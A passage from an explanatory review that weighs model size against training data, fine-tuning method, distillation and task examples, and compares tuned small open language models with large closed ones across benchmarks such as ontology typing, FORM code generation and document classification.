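The term-typing score rose from 36 for the 9B model to 58 for the 27B model because the larger model gave far fewer wrong answers, 32 instead of 98, even though it found three fewer correct classes. The smallest model accepted an average of seven candidates per term, and on OBI, a biomedical ontology, it seems to have accepted all ten every time. So the small models mostly failed to reject wrong options. A few hundred training examples could plausibly teach them to do that, so the sweep may exaggerate how much size would matter after fine-tuning.

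The figures are also quite uncertain. Each term accounts for 3.4 points of recall on MatWerk and 5.3 on MFOEM, a medical ontology with 19 terms in the test. By a standard calculation, precision on MatWerk is between about 16 and 30 percent for the 9B model and between 32 and 57 percent for the 27B model. The real ranges are wider, because many answers concern the same term. The 27B model is probably better, but the true gain could easily be 11 or 33 points instead of the 22 in the table. On OBI, with 53 terms, the score rose from 20 to 31. On MFOEM it rose by only 4 points, which could be chance.

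The taxonomy tests have hundreds of questions or more, so their results are less noisy. On these tests, the Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 9B all did about equally poorly, and the 27B model did clearly better on all four ontologies. GPT-5.5, whose size is not public, did far better than every open model on both tasks.

Size did not help everywhere. In a third task, identifying other kinds of relations, the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 1.2 on one abstract materials ontology and the largest scored 1.3.

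### Whether total or active parameters count as size

The ontology results seem to support both ways of measuring an MoE model's size. The 122B MoE model has 4.5 times as many total parameters as the dense 27B model, but only about a third as many active ones. The dense model won on term typing in all three ontologies that had this test, as expected from the active count, while the 122B model won on taxonomy discovery in all four, as expected from the total count.

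A newer release makes even this pattern doubtful. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 each include a dense 27B model and an MoE model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. On taxonomy discovery, the Qwen3.5 MoE model beat its dense counterpart on three of the four ontologies. In Qwen3.6, the dense model won on all four. The parameter counts are the same in both releases, so something else Alibaba changed must have caused the reversal.

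Experiments in which the researchers train every model themselves avoid this problem. At Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to find out how much computation an MoE architecture saves. They define its efficiency leverage as

efficiency leverage = compute a dense model needs / compute the MoE model needs

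for the same loss. The leverage grew when a smaller share of the experts, the separate blocks of weights, worked on each token. It also grew with the amount of training.

To test their formula, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The two were about equal on average over a large set of tests, at 45.5 for the MoE model and 44.0 for the dense one. Individual results varied widely, with the MoE model 16 points ahead on one programming test and 12 points behind on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The MoE model has nearly three times as many total parameters as the dense one and one-seventh as many active ones, so neither count would have predicted similar averages. They conclude that neither is a reliable guide to performance by itself.

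Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, studied how total and active parameter counts affect different skills. They trained families of MoE models on the same 125 billion tokens. Within a family, they could add experts without changing how many each token went through, which raised the total parameter count but not the active count.

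Adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss and steadily improved scores on trivia questions and on choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. On school mathematics problems, adding experts raised scores at first and then lowered them, even though the loss was still falling. Letting each token use more experts improved the mathematics scores, even among models with the same number of training tokens per total parameter. A separate set of models trained mostly on code showed similar results on programming tests.

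The researchers think that with a fixed amount of text, more experts means less training for each one. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion total parameters in these experiments. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the scores, but neither it nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the pattern set by the architecture in pretraining. All of these models are small by current standards, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that more text could make using more experts worthwhile for reasoning too. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model had about 21 training tokens per total parameter and the smaller one about 113, so neither seems short of text by this measure.

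If the amount of computation is fixed instead of the amount of text, a model with fewer active parameters can train on more text. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that, with computation fixed, the best models had lower loss when a larger share of their parameters was inactive. These models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that MoE models can beat dense ones even when both have the same limit on total parameters or memory.

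MoE models need enough training text for this advantage to appear. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones when trained on 200 million tokens but better when trained on 4 billion. With 20 million active parameters, they did worse at 400 million tokens and better at 2 billion. A comparison on one dataset can therefore favor either architecture, depending on the dataset's size.

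Total parameters probably matter more for remembering facts, and active parameters for working through problems. The first claim agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments, and total parameters also predict how well released models recall facts. The second claim rests mainly on Nakamura's small models. The larger DeepSeek-V4, an MoE model, has 200 times as many total parameters as a tuned 8B dense model but only about 6 times as many active ones. If both claims are right, the 8B model should be much further behind on obscure facts than on reasoning.

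### Weaknesses of the design

Tan and colleagues treat parameter count as the only variable in their sweep because the Qwen2.5 models share an architecture. For that to be true, Alibaba must also have pretrained every size on the same text for the same number of tokens, which the shared name doesn't guarantee. A developer may train its small models for longer relative to their size, or on the outputs of a larger model, and either would make size look less important than it is. If the largest models got better or more data, size would look more important.

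Differences in training can affect scores as much as differences in size. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama 3 70B solved about 50 percent of the mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 72B about 59 percent, the same gap as between the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models. On the MatWerk term-typing test, Qwen3.6 27B scored 21.5 points lower than Qwen3.5 27B, almost exactly the gain from 9B to 27B within Qwen3.5.

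Tan and colleagues also tested several released Qwen3 models without training them further. The 4B model solved 41.8 percent of the mathematics problems, the 8B model 36.6, the 14B model 38.8 and the 32B model 41.2. In a sweep of these models alone, size would appear not to matter for mathematics. Qwen3 4B also solved about twice as many problems as the Qwen2.5 3B models did after their extra training, so better training by the developer can improve a small model as much as several steps up in size.

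Training settings also complicate comparisons between model sizes. A learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) that suits a 7B model may be wrong for a 72B one. Tan and colleagues used the same settings for every size, and Kanatov and colleagues reported no search for better ones. If the best settings differ by size, a comparison with fixed settings partly measures how well those settings suit each model.

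The experiments that control training best are the furthest from the practical question. Within each comparison, Nakamura's and Tian's models were trained on the same data, but they are small, and the researchers mostly tested them without fine-tuning on a narrow task. The sweeps that include fine-tuning use released models, so they control training less well.

The range of sizes is also limited. The largest dense model in these sweeps has 72 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's largest has 1.6 trillion in total, and the strongest closed models may be larger still. Tan and colleagues saw learning speed level off above 32B, but they tested only the 72B model beyond that point and could not check whether the trend continues. If active parameters are what counts for mathematics, the gap in the evidence may be smaller than the totals suggest, because the larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion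 parameters per token, fewer than the dense 72B model. Total parameters matter more for recalling facts, and by that measure the DeepSeek model, which anyone can already download, is 22 times the size of the largest dense model in these sweeps.

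## Experiments that keep size fixed and change the training

Unlike a size sweep, these experiments train several models with the same number of parameters and change one stage of their training. They show how much an 8B model can improve without adding parameters. They also separate the improvements that someone who downloads a finished model could make from those that only its developer could have made.

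### Better pretraining text

Researchers who propose a new training corpus often test it with their own architecture and settings, so a better score could come from the corpus, the architecture or the settings. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) removed that ambiguity in *DataComp-LM* by fixing the architecture and training settings at each of several model sizes. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 experiments with different selections of text.

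When language models with 7 billion parameters were trained on 280 billion tokens, changing only the filter that chose which pages to keep raised the MMLU exam score from 35 to 44 percent. The best filter was a simple classifier that uses pairs of neighboring words, although it needed carefully chosen examples of good and bad pages. A 7B model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the final selection scored 64 percent, while Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent after up to 6.6 times as much computation.

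*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, varied both the training text and the model size. The company used a language model to rewrite good web pages, for example as questions and answers, and compared the result with other corpora. Every model in the table trained on 180 billion tokens, and the scores are average accuracy on 14 tests.

| Pretraining text | 3B model | 8B model | Gain from size |
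|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama (lightly cleaned web text) | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| WRAP (web text rewritten as questions and answers) | 55.3 | 58.4 | 3.1 |
| Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories by a language model) | 55.8 | 58.6 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-Synth (rewritten high-quality web pages) | 58.8 | 61.1 | 2.3 |
| BeyondWeb | 60.8 | 63.7 | 2.9 |

The 3B model trained on BeyondWeb beat the 8B models trained on RedPajama, WRAP and Cosmopedia, and came within 0.3 points of the 8B model trained on Nemotron-Synth. Switching from RedPajama to BeyondWeb added 7.3 points at 3B and 7.1 at 8B. Because the gain was nearly the same at both sizes, the effects of text and size can be separated, and the better text added more than twice as many points as the step from 3B to 8B. A comparison with a closed model doesn't allow this, because not all four scores are known.

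DatologyAI sells this kind of curation. It also started from cleaner web pages than those used for the WRAP text, so some of the lead may come from the source pages. The 8B models had only about 22 training tokens per parameter, against 1,875 for an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With so little text, the shortage of data accounts for more of the avoidable loss (0.29) than model size does (0.175) under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, so better text might matter unusually much.

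However, a 1B model that trained on a trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter, still gained 6.7 points from the switch to better text. Better text seems to help even small models that have already trained on plenty of text.

A stronger objection is that part of the gain could come from practice with the format, since BeyondWeb turns web pages into questions and answers and most of the 14 tests consist of questions. Fine-tuning on a few hundred task examples would supply that practice anyway. None of these models was fine-tuned, so the experiment can't show how much of the 7-point gain would remain after fine-tuning.

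### Reasoning text before post-training

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tracked the effect of pretraining text through later stages of training. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. For one model, they used only general web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, they replaced a fifth of the tokens with worked answers to mathematics, programming and science questions. They then trained all four on the same small, high-quality set of example answers with long chains of reasoning.

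| Reasoning text in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, but twice as much fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The two columns use different tests, and the second set is harder, so the numbers should only be compared within a column. (The paper also gives the first model's score after fine-tuning as 26.6, apparently an average over several fine-tuning sets.)

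Doubling the fine-tuning data helped the first model, but it still did worse than every model that had seen reasoning text earlier. Adding the small set to the large one made no difference to scores measured after pretraining, but raised scores measured after fine-tuning by 4 points. Someone choosing between two open models by their scores before tuning could therefore pick the one that does worse after it.

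Akter and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the two extreme cases. The model without reasoning text averaged 37.9 and the one with both sets averaged 56.7. This 19-point gap is about as large as the one Tan and colleagues found between 7B and 32B models in their mathematics sweep, though the tests differ. On AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, the two models scored 12 and 45 percent.

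Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a weak foundation. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because it doesn't test whether the same reasoning text would help as much if it came later. A fifth of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, so the first model probably still saw far less reasoning text in total, even with its fine-tuning set doubled. But few people who tune an open model can train on that many tokens, so for them the foundation is effectively fixed. If a closed developer put much more reasoning text into pretraining, part of its model's lead existed before fine-tuning.

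### More pretraining in one field

An outsider can continue pretraining a finished model on documents from one field. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for German medicine with eight Qwen models from 0.5B to 8B. They trained each model on a single pass through 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages, then blended the new weights with the original ones to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Training the 7B model took about 250 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

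Each adapted model was compared with the next larger model in the same family, which had no extra medical training. On multiple-choice medical questions, the adapted 0.6B and 1.7B Qwen3 models reached about 85 percent of the larger model's accuracy, and the 4B and 8B models reached more than 92.5 percent.

These numbers make the training look more effective than it was, because they compare accuracies and don't measure how much of the gap the training closed. If the larger model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, a model at 85 percent of its level answers 51 percent correctly and is still 9 points behind. The numbers also depend on how accurate the smaller model was before training. Qwen3 8B barely improved during the medical training, so it must already have been close to the 14B model. Doll and colleagues conclude that accuracy still depends mainly on size.

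Preference tests mostly show a wider remaining gap. GPT-5-mini compared pairs of free-text answers to medical questions, and the researchers turned its choices into a score on which 0.5 means two models are equally good.

| Adapted model | Compared with | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 |

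Only the 7B model came close to the next larger one. When the judge compared each model with an earlier version of itself, the score reached 90 percent of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while multiple-choice accuracy needed 3.5 billion. The estimates for single models are imprecise, and with only six models, the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). But ratings of separate aspects fit the same pattern. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training. A model's answers can therefore start to read like a doctor's well before its medical knowledge improves.

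The slow growth of knowledge is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments, in which models had to be trained on a fact hundreds of times before they could use it reliably. Doll's models were trained on each page once, so they could store a fact well only if many pages repeated it. Where facts matter most, Doll and colleagues recommend letting the model look up medical sources, which adds knowledge without adding parameters.

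### How many task examples are enough

The person tuning a model chooses how many task examples to use, and too few can make the model worse. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) tuned models to sort the release notes of app updates into seven categories, such as new features, bug fixes and marketing. They used 100, 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples labeled by people and tested each model on 1,000 other notes. The scores in the table are macro-F1.

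| Model | Instructions only | Tuned on 2,000 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.287 | 0.538 | 0.251 |
| Mistral Small | 0.501 | 0.644 | 0.143 |
| Mistral Large | 0.586 | 0.694 | 0.108 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.440 | 0.710 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.657 | 0.715 | 0.058 |

(The paper prints 0.607 for the tuned Mistral Large, but the seven category scores it lists average 0.694.)

The weakest models gained the most from tuning. It cut Mistral Large's lead over Ministral 8B from 0.30 to 0.16 and nearly eliminated GPT-4.1's lead over its smaller counterpart.

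With fewer examples, though, tuning sometimes lowered scores. When the training examples had the natural mix of categories, the tuned versions of Mistral Small and Mistral Large both scored lower than the untuned ones until they had 2,000 examples. GPT-4.1 also scored below its untuned version at 500. When the researchers gave every category the same number of examples, Mistral Small overtook its untuned version at 1,000 and Mistral Large at 2,000. On a second task, sorting product reviews, Nowak and colleagues found no such dip.

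In the scaling formula of Lin and colleagues, more examples never hurt, so it can't produce a dip. The dip probably comes from the rare categories. Only 11 of the 1,000 test notes were about marketing, so 250 training examples with the natural mix would contain about three. A model tuned on them mostly learns that marketing is an unlikely answer, while an untuned one can still recognize it from the description in the prompt. This lowers macro-F1 a lot, because the 11 marketing notes count as much as the 400 notes in the largest category.

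No single number of examples is enough in every case. In Šuppa and Kopčan's comparison, 500 closed nearly all of the gap to published methods, whereas the researchers behind the medical-interview study suspected that 3,000 dialogues were too few for their 72B model. Anyone whose tuned model trails a closed one can easily check whether more examples would help by tuning it again on half of them. If the score drops a lot, adding examples to the full set would probably improve the model.

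### When LoRA runs out of room

LoRA might hold a small model back, because the matrices it adds have a limited capacity, which grows with their rank. Thinking Machines, which sells a LoRA training service, tested ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate each time. The loss fell as fast as with full fine-tuning until the added weights reached their capacity, which happened sooner at low ranks. After that it fell more slowly.

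A rough calculation shows when this happens. Adding rank-16 matrices to all the layers of an 8B model gives about 44 million new weights. At 2 bits per weight, the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the new weights hold about 88 million bits. If each token of a training answer contains one bit that the model didn't already know, they fill up after about 88 million tokens, or roughly 18,000 written solutions of 5,000 tokens each.

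Choosing one of seven categories takes at most about 2.8 bits, so the labels on the 2,000 examples for sorting release notes contain fewer than 6,000 bits. LoRA has thousands of times more capacity than an ordinary labeling task needs.

When LoRA does worse on such a task, there must be another reason, and Alderete and colleagues found that it can be the learning rate. They trained their small safety classifiers on 29,095 prompts, up to 15 times per setup. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points. When they chose both rates with the same search, which they did only for the encoder, the two methods performed equally well. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

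LoRA has more trouble when a model must absorb many new facts. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025), models had to memorize random mappings, which have no pattern to exploit. On one version of the task, LoRA ended 3.15 above the lowest possible loss even at rank 256, compared with 1.47 for full fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing the rank soon stopped helping models learn new knowledge, while using a larger Qwen2.5 model kept helping. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), however, LoRA at higher ranks matched full training of a 1B model on questions about the news.

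*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit the calculation. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,700 example conversations to handle insurance claims step by step. A language model judge scored task success at 4.47 for full fine-tuning but only 2.10 for LoRA, even at rank 128. LoRA at that rank adds about 350 million weights to an 8B model, or about 130,000 per conversation, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. The learning rate or the choice of layers could explain the gap.

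LoRA's training loss may also have been only slightly worse, with small errors at each step adding up to failure over a whole procedure. Thinking Machines measured loss in its supervised experiments, so it would not have detected this. Until someone measures both loss and success on whole procedures in the same models, people tuning for long procedures should try full fine-tuning before they conclude that their model is too small.

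*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when they score the same on a task. LoRA can also reduce a model's general ability. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), tuning on a tool-use task left Qwen3-4B with 61 percent of its earlier score on general multiple-choice tests and Gemma 4 E4B with about 80 percent. The loss may not matter on the narrow task, but it makes the tuned model less reliable on unusual inputs.

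### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs even fewer trainable weights than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In the mathematics experiments by Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at every rank, including 1. Each attempt at a problem provides little more than whether the answer was right, which is about one bit of information. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 matrices for an 8B model have about 3 million weights.

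The same argument suggests that reinforcement learning with one bit of feedback per attempt teaches facts very slowly, though it can make a model use a method more often if the model sometimes finds that method by itself. This may be why *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) describes supervised tuning first, to give a small model knowledge of its field, and reinforcement learning afterwards.

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results on small models. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that it consistently beat supervised tuning on legal translation. But *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that it failed to raise Qwen3-4B above its starting level. The paper suggests that the model was too small and that Alibaba had already optimized it so heavily that it couldn't specialize without losing general reasoning ability. If so, the best small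 open models may have less to gain from reinforcement learning than older ones.

### What a student learns from a teacher

People who lack labeled examples can use a stronger model to write them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the models had hardly closed the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, much as Doll's models first learned to sound medical.

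Later distillation methods usually train the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. Alderete and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a student with 770 million parameters beat a prompted 540-billion-parameter model from its teacher's family, PaLM, on the tasks the student had trained for. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, the small, high-quality set of examples came from strong teacher models. The three models that had seen reasoning text in pretraining averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the much larger and more varied set.

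How much a student gains also depends on its pretraining. After tuning on the same teacher examples, the model pretrained without reasoning text scored 29.9 and the best model scored 51.0. All four students had 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. The gain also didn't extend to following instructions, where the models scored 43.6 after tuning on the teacher examples and 54.6 after tuning on the larger set.

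The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than the extra text. Alderete and colleagues trained LoRA models to write a one-sentence reason after the safe-or-unsafe verdict. This added 4.0 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length added nothing. Because the model writes its verdict first, the reason can't affect the verdict at test time and must have helped by changing the weights during training. In earlier work they review, shuffling the words of the explanations preserved most of the gain, so a student model may mainly learn which features of the input matter.

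Distillation during pretraining shows a similar limit. Cosmopedia consists of text that a large mixture-of-experts model wrote from its own knowledge. *BeyondWeb* compared it with summaries that an 8B model wrote of web pages. 1B students scored about 47 percent when trained with either, and 45.5 percent without synthetic text. The larger teacher apparently contributed mostly a denser presentation of facts already on the web.

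Gaps in what student models learn are easiest to see outside their training data. Alderete's small models beat an untuned 8B model on familiar kinds of prompts but trailed it by 8 to 23 points on prompts written to trick safety filters. They also flagged 27 to 66 percent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the 8B model. A narrow test set drawn from the same source as the training examples would not have revealed either problem.

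### How large these effects are compared with size

In the BeyondWeb experiment, increasing model size 2.7 times, from 3B to 8B, added about 3 points. If every further 2.7-fold increase also added 3 points, the 7-point gap between the worst training text, RedPajama, and the best, BeyondWeb, would be equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in size. But RedPajama is only lightly cleaned, and a serious developer would use something better. BeyondWeb's gain over Nemotron-Synth, the strongest competitor, was 2.6 points at 8B, which is equivalent to a two- to threefold increase in size.

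Better pretraining can thus make up for a severalfold difference in size, and possibly a larger one on hard reasoning. It is unlikely to make up for a 200-fold difference, such as that between the total parameters of an 8B model and the larger DeepSeek-V4. Frontier developers can also use good data, and in the BeyondWeb experiment both model sizes gained almost equally from it.

The tuning method matters less on labeling tasks. In the safety experiment, choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the score by 2 to 3 points at most, and made no difference once the encoder's learning rates were right. The number and mix of examples can matter more, since the tuned Mistral models went from worse than their untuned versions to clearly better as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples.

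Nearly all of these results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because training larger models takes far more computing time. *DataComp-LM* has five standard sizes of training run, from one that takes 26 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip to a 7B model trained on 276 billion tokens, which takes 7,300 hours. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, needed about 850 times as much computation as that 7B run. On the same chips at the same efficiency, it would take around 6 million hours. Comparing five kinds of training text would take five such runs, or about 30 million hours.

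Experiments on small models can help predict results for larger ones. Li and colleagues ranked ten datasets using models of several sizes. The results for 3B models correlated almost perfectly with those for 7B models (0.98), and the results for 400-million-parameter models did so less closely (0.84). This suggests that better text stays better as models grow, at least up to 7B. It is weaker evidence of how many points the text adds at a hundred times that size. The companies that could afford to find out compete on their training data and rarely publish such comparisons.

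## Direct tests of tuned small models against frontier models

The best-known early comparison is *LoRA Land* (2024), from the fine-tuning company Predibase. Its researchers used LoRA to tune ten small open models on each of 31 tasks, and 224 of the resulting 310 models beat GPT-4, which was prompted but not tuned. GPT-4 stayed ahead mostly on broad tests, such as Python programming and MMLU.

That count is out of date because closed models are far stronger now, but tests from 2025 and 2026 have also produced both wins and losses for small tuned models. Most of these tests used closed models at least one release older than GPT-5.6, so a small model's narrow win might not hold against a current closed model.

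### Where the small model leads

Christou and Tsoumakas gave each model a sentence with two marked names and asked for the relation between them, such as where an organization is based or where a person studied. They tuned five open models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 examples per run. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the list of allowed relations but no worked examples. The table shows F1 scores averaged over seven test sets, mostly news, Wikipedia and other web text.

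| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, tuned | 2 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, tuned | none | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 2 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | none | 0.821 |
| RoBERTa (125M encoder), tuned | none | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.662 |

The half-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 0.135 to 0.021 when neither model gets examples in the prompt. The 3B Llama model keeps a lead of 0.128 under the same conditions, so its advantage does come from tuning. Tuned models can also be sensitive to changes in the prompt. A tuned Qwen2.5 3B model scored 0.824 with two examples but only 0.277 without them, because it answered with labels from other datasets.

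Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the lead to training on the task. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, did about as well as the tuned language models, and moving from the 0.5B to the 3B Qwen2.5 model lowered the average by 0.004.

The second win is in screening documents for sensitive content. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Ivan Dobrovolskyi used LoRA to tune Qwen 3.5 27B on about 78,000 samples covering seven categories, such as medical, financial and safe, and 51 subcategories. On 1,000 test documents, the tuned model chose the right category 95.0 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 75.4 and 79.9 percent. The tuned model chose the right subcategory about half the time, compared with 12 to 23 percent for the closed models.

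Much of the tuned model's lead came from harmless documents. It flagged 2 percent of them as sensitive or dangerous, while the closed models flagged 22 to 63 percent. The scoring rule contributed to this gap by counting a model's most severe finding as its answer, so a model that mentioned a possible concern in a harmless document got that document wrong.

The untuned 27B model scored 86.3 percent and beat all four closed models, so size can't explain why they did worse here. Dobrovolskyi concludes that tuning mainly taught the model to stick to the fixed list of labels. Tuning added 8.7 points on the seven categories but 29.2 on the 51 subcategories.

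Dobrovolskyi wrote both the synthetic test documents and the training set, so the test may favor the tuned model. In a second test, on 500 documents from six public sources, the tuned model scored 93.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.4 percent. Five of those sources seem to have supplied training data too, though not the same documents, and on them the tuned model led by 14 points. The sixth was a set of medical transcripts that Dobrovolskyi had deliberately excluded from training. The tuned model got 82 percent of those right and wrongly labeled the rest as personal information, while the untuned model and all three closed models in this test got 100 percent. The tuning caused this loss, because the model was the same size before and after.

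The largest win for small tuned models over much bigger ones is in writing programs for FORM, a system that particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions. Little FORM code exists on the web. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, found that without documentation no model could write a working program for any of 100 open-ended tasks.

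Chargeishvili generated training data by having a DeepSeek model write candidate programs. He kept those that ran in FORM and that a second model, GLM-5.2, judged to match their instructions. With tutorial programs and questions about the language added, the training set had 4,633 examples. Tuning Qwen3-8B on them took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The untuned models, all open, were given the first 6,000 characters of a FORM guide, and every model had one attempt per task. The table shows how often each model's program produced the right output.

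| Test | Tasks | Tuned 8B model | Best untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified calculations | 664 | 97.7% | 75.5% (GLM-5.2) |
| Open-ended instructions | 89 | 18.0% | 5.6% (GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) |
| Programs from a tutorial | 41 | 14.6% | 22.0% (GLM-5.2) |
| Complex multi-step tasks | 22 | 50.0% | 59.1% (GLM-5.3) |

GLM-5.2 has 756 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. The tuned model's leads on the first two tests are too large to be chance, but the last two tests have so few tasks that its deficits there could easily be chance. But the same method produced both the training examples and the open-ended test, and Chargeishvili acknowledges that the tuned model may have learned some of the method's arbitrary habits. The tutorial test was independent of that method, and the tuned model did not lead on it.

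Chargeishvili argues that the large models' size didn't help because their pretraining text contained practically no FORM code. The study included no closed models, partly because of the cost and partly because their providers change them without notice. A frontier closed model might have done better than GLM-5.2, though the same explanation would apply if its pretraining text also lacked FORM code.

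### Where the small model trails

American records of violent deaths combine coroner and police reports, which trained staff read to mark circumstances such as an eviction or a family conflict. In *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction*, Martin, Feng and Peng (2026) selected 25 circumstances that a reader has to infer, leaving out those that a keyword such as "depression" would reveal. They tuned RoBERTa on about 192,000 records and tested it on 200 records for each circumstance, half of them positive.

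RoBERTa's average F1 was 0.800. GPT-5.2 scored 0.855 when the prompt gave only the name of the circumstance, and 0.883 when it also gave the definition, rules and examples from the official coding manual. A simple rule for choosing between the two prompts raised its score to 0.893. Llama 3 70B, an open model, also beat RoBERTa, scoring 0.838 with the manual and no tuning.

Martin and colleagues think the cause is a shortage of examples of rare circumstances, and their results support this. The table averages their published scores in three groups. It leaves out one circumstance with only 18 training cases, on which they couldn't test RoBERTa.

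| Positive training cases per circumstance | Number of circumstances | RoBERTa, tuned | GPT-5.2 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 to 777 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 1,264 to 4,189 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 5,921 to 61,249 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

With enough examples, the small model, RoBERTa, did as well as GPT-5.2 even on circumstances that Martin and colleagues had chosen for being difficult. RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens of each record, while the larger models got 3,500 characters, or about 800 tokens. This may have lowered its scores on long records.

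Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap*, tuned three open models to explain C programming errors to beginners. They trained the models on 40,000 real student errors, with explanations written by GPT-4.1. Four teachers then ranked eight explanations for each of 100 errors from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), without knowing which system had written which.

GPT-4.1 came first with an average rank of 3.09. The tuned Qwen3 32B averaged 3.60, the tuned Qwen3 4B 4.12 and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B 4.27. Tuning improved the 4B model's average rank from 5.50 and the 8B model's from 6.13, but barely changed the 32B model's, which had been 3.62. The teachers judged 89 percent of the tuned 4B model's explanations technically correct, against 92 percent of GPT-4.1's. The difference was larger for completeness, at 77 and 87 percent.

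Lee Solano and colleagues point out that the quality of GPT-4.1's explanations limits what a model can learn from them. That can't be the whole reason for the gap, because the tuned 4B and 32B models learned from the same explanations and teachers still ranked the larger one higher, though the difference is within the margin of error. The 32B model didn't improve with tuning, which suggests that it could already explain errors about as well as this kind of training allows. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from size or pretraining.

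Legal studies also find that small specialized models trail the best large ones, but they rarely isolate the reason. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026) describes a compact model that turns legal texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find related ones. It scored 75.1 percent on a retrieval benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's general text-embedding-3-large at 70.8 but behind the commercial legal model voyage-law-2, which reportedly scored 79.6. Its developers attribute the 4.5-point gap to the commercial model's larger scale or its proprietary training data, but the comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

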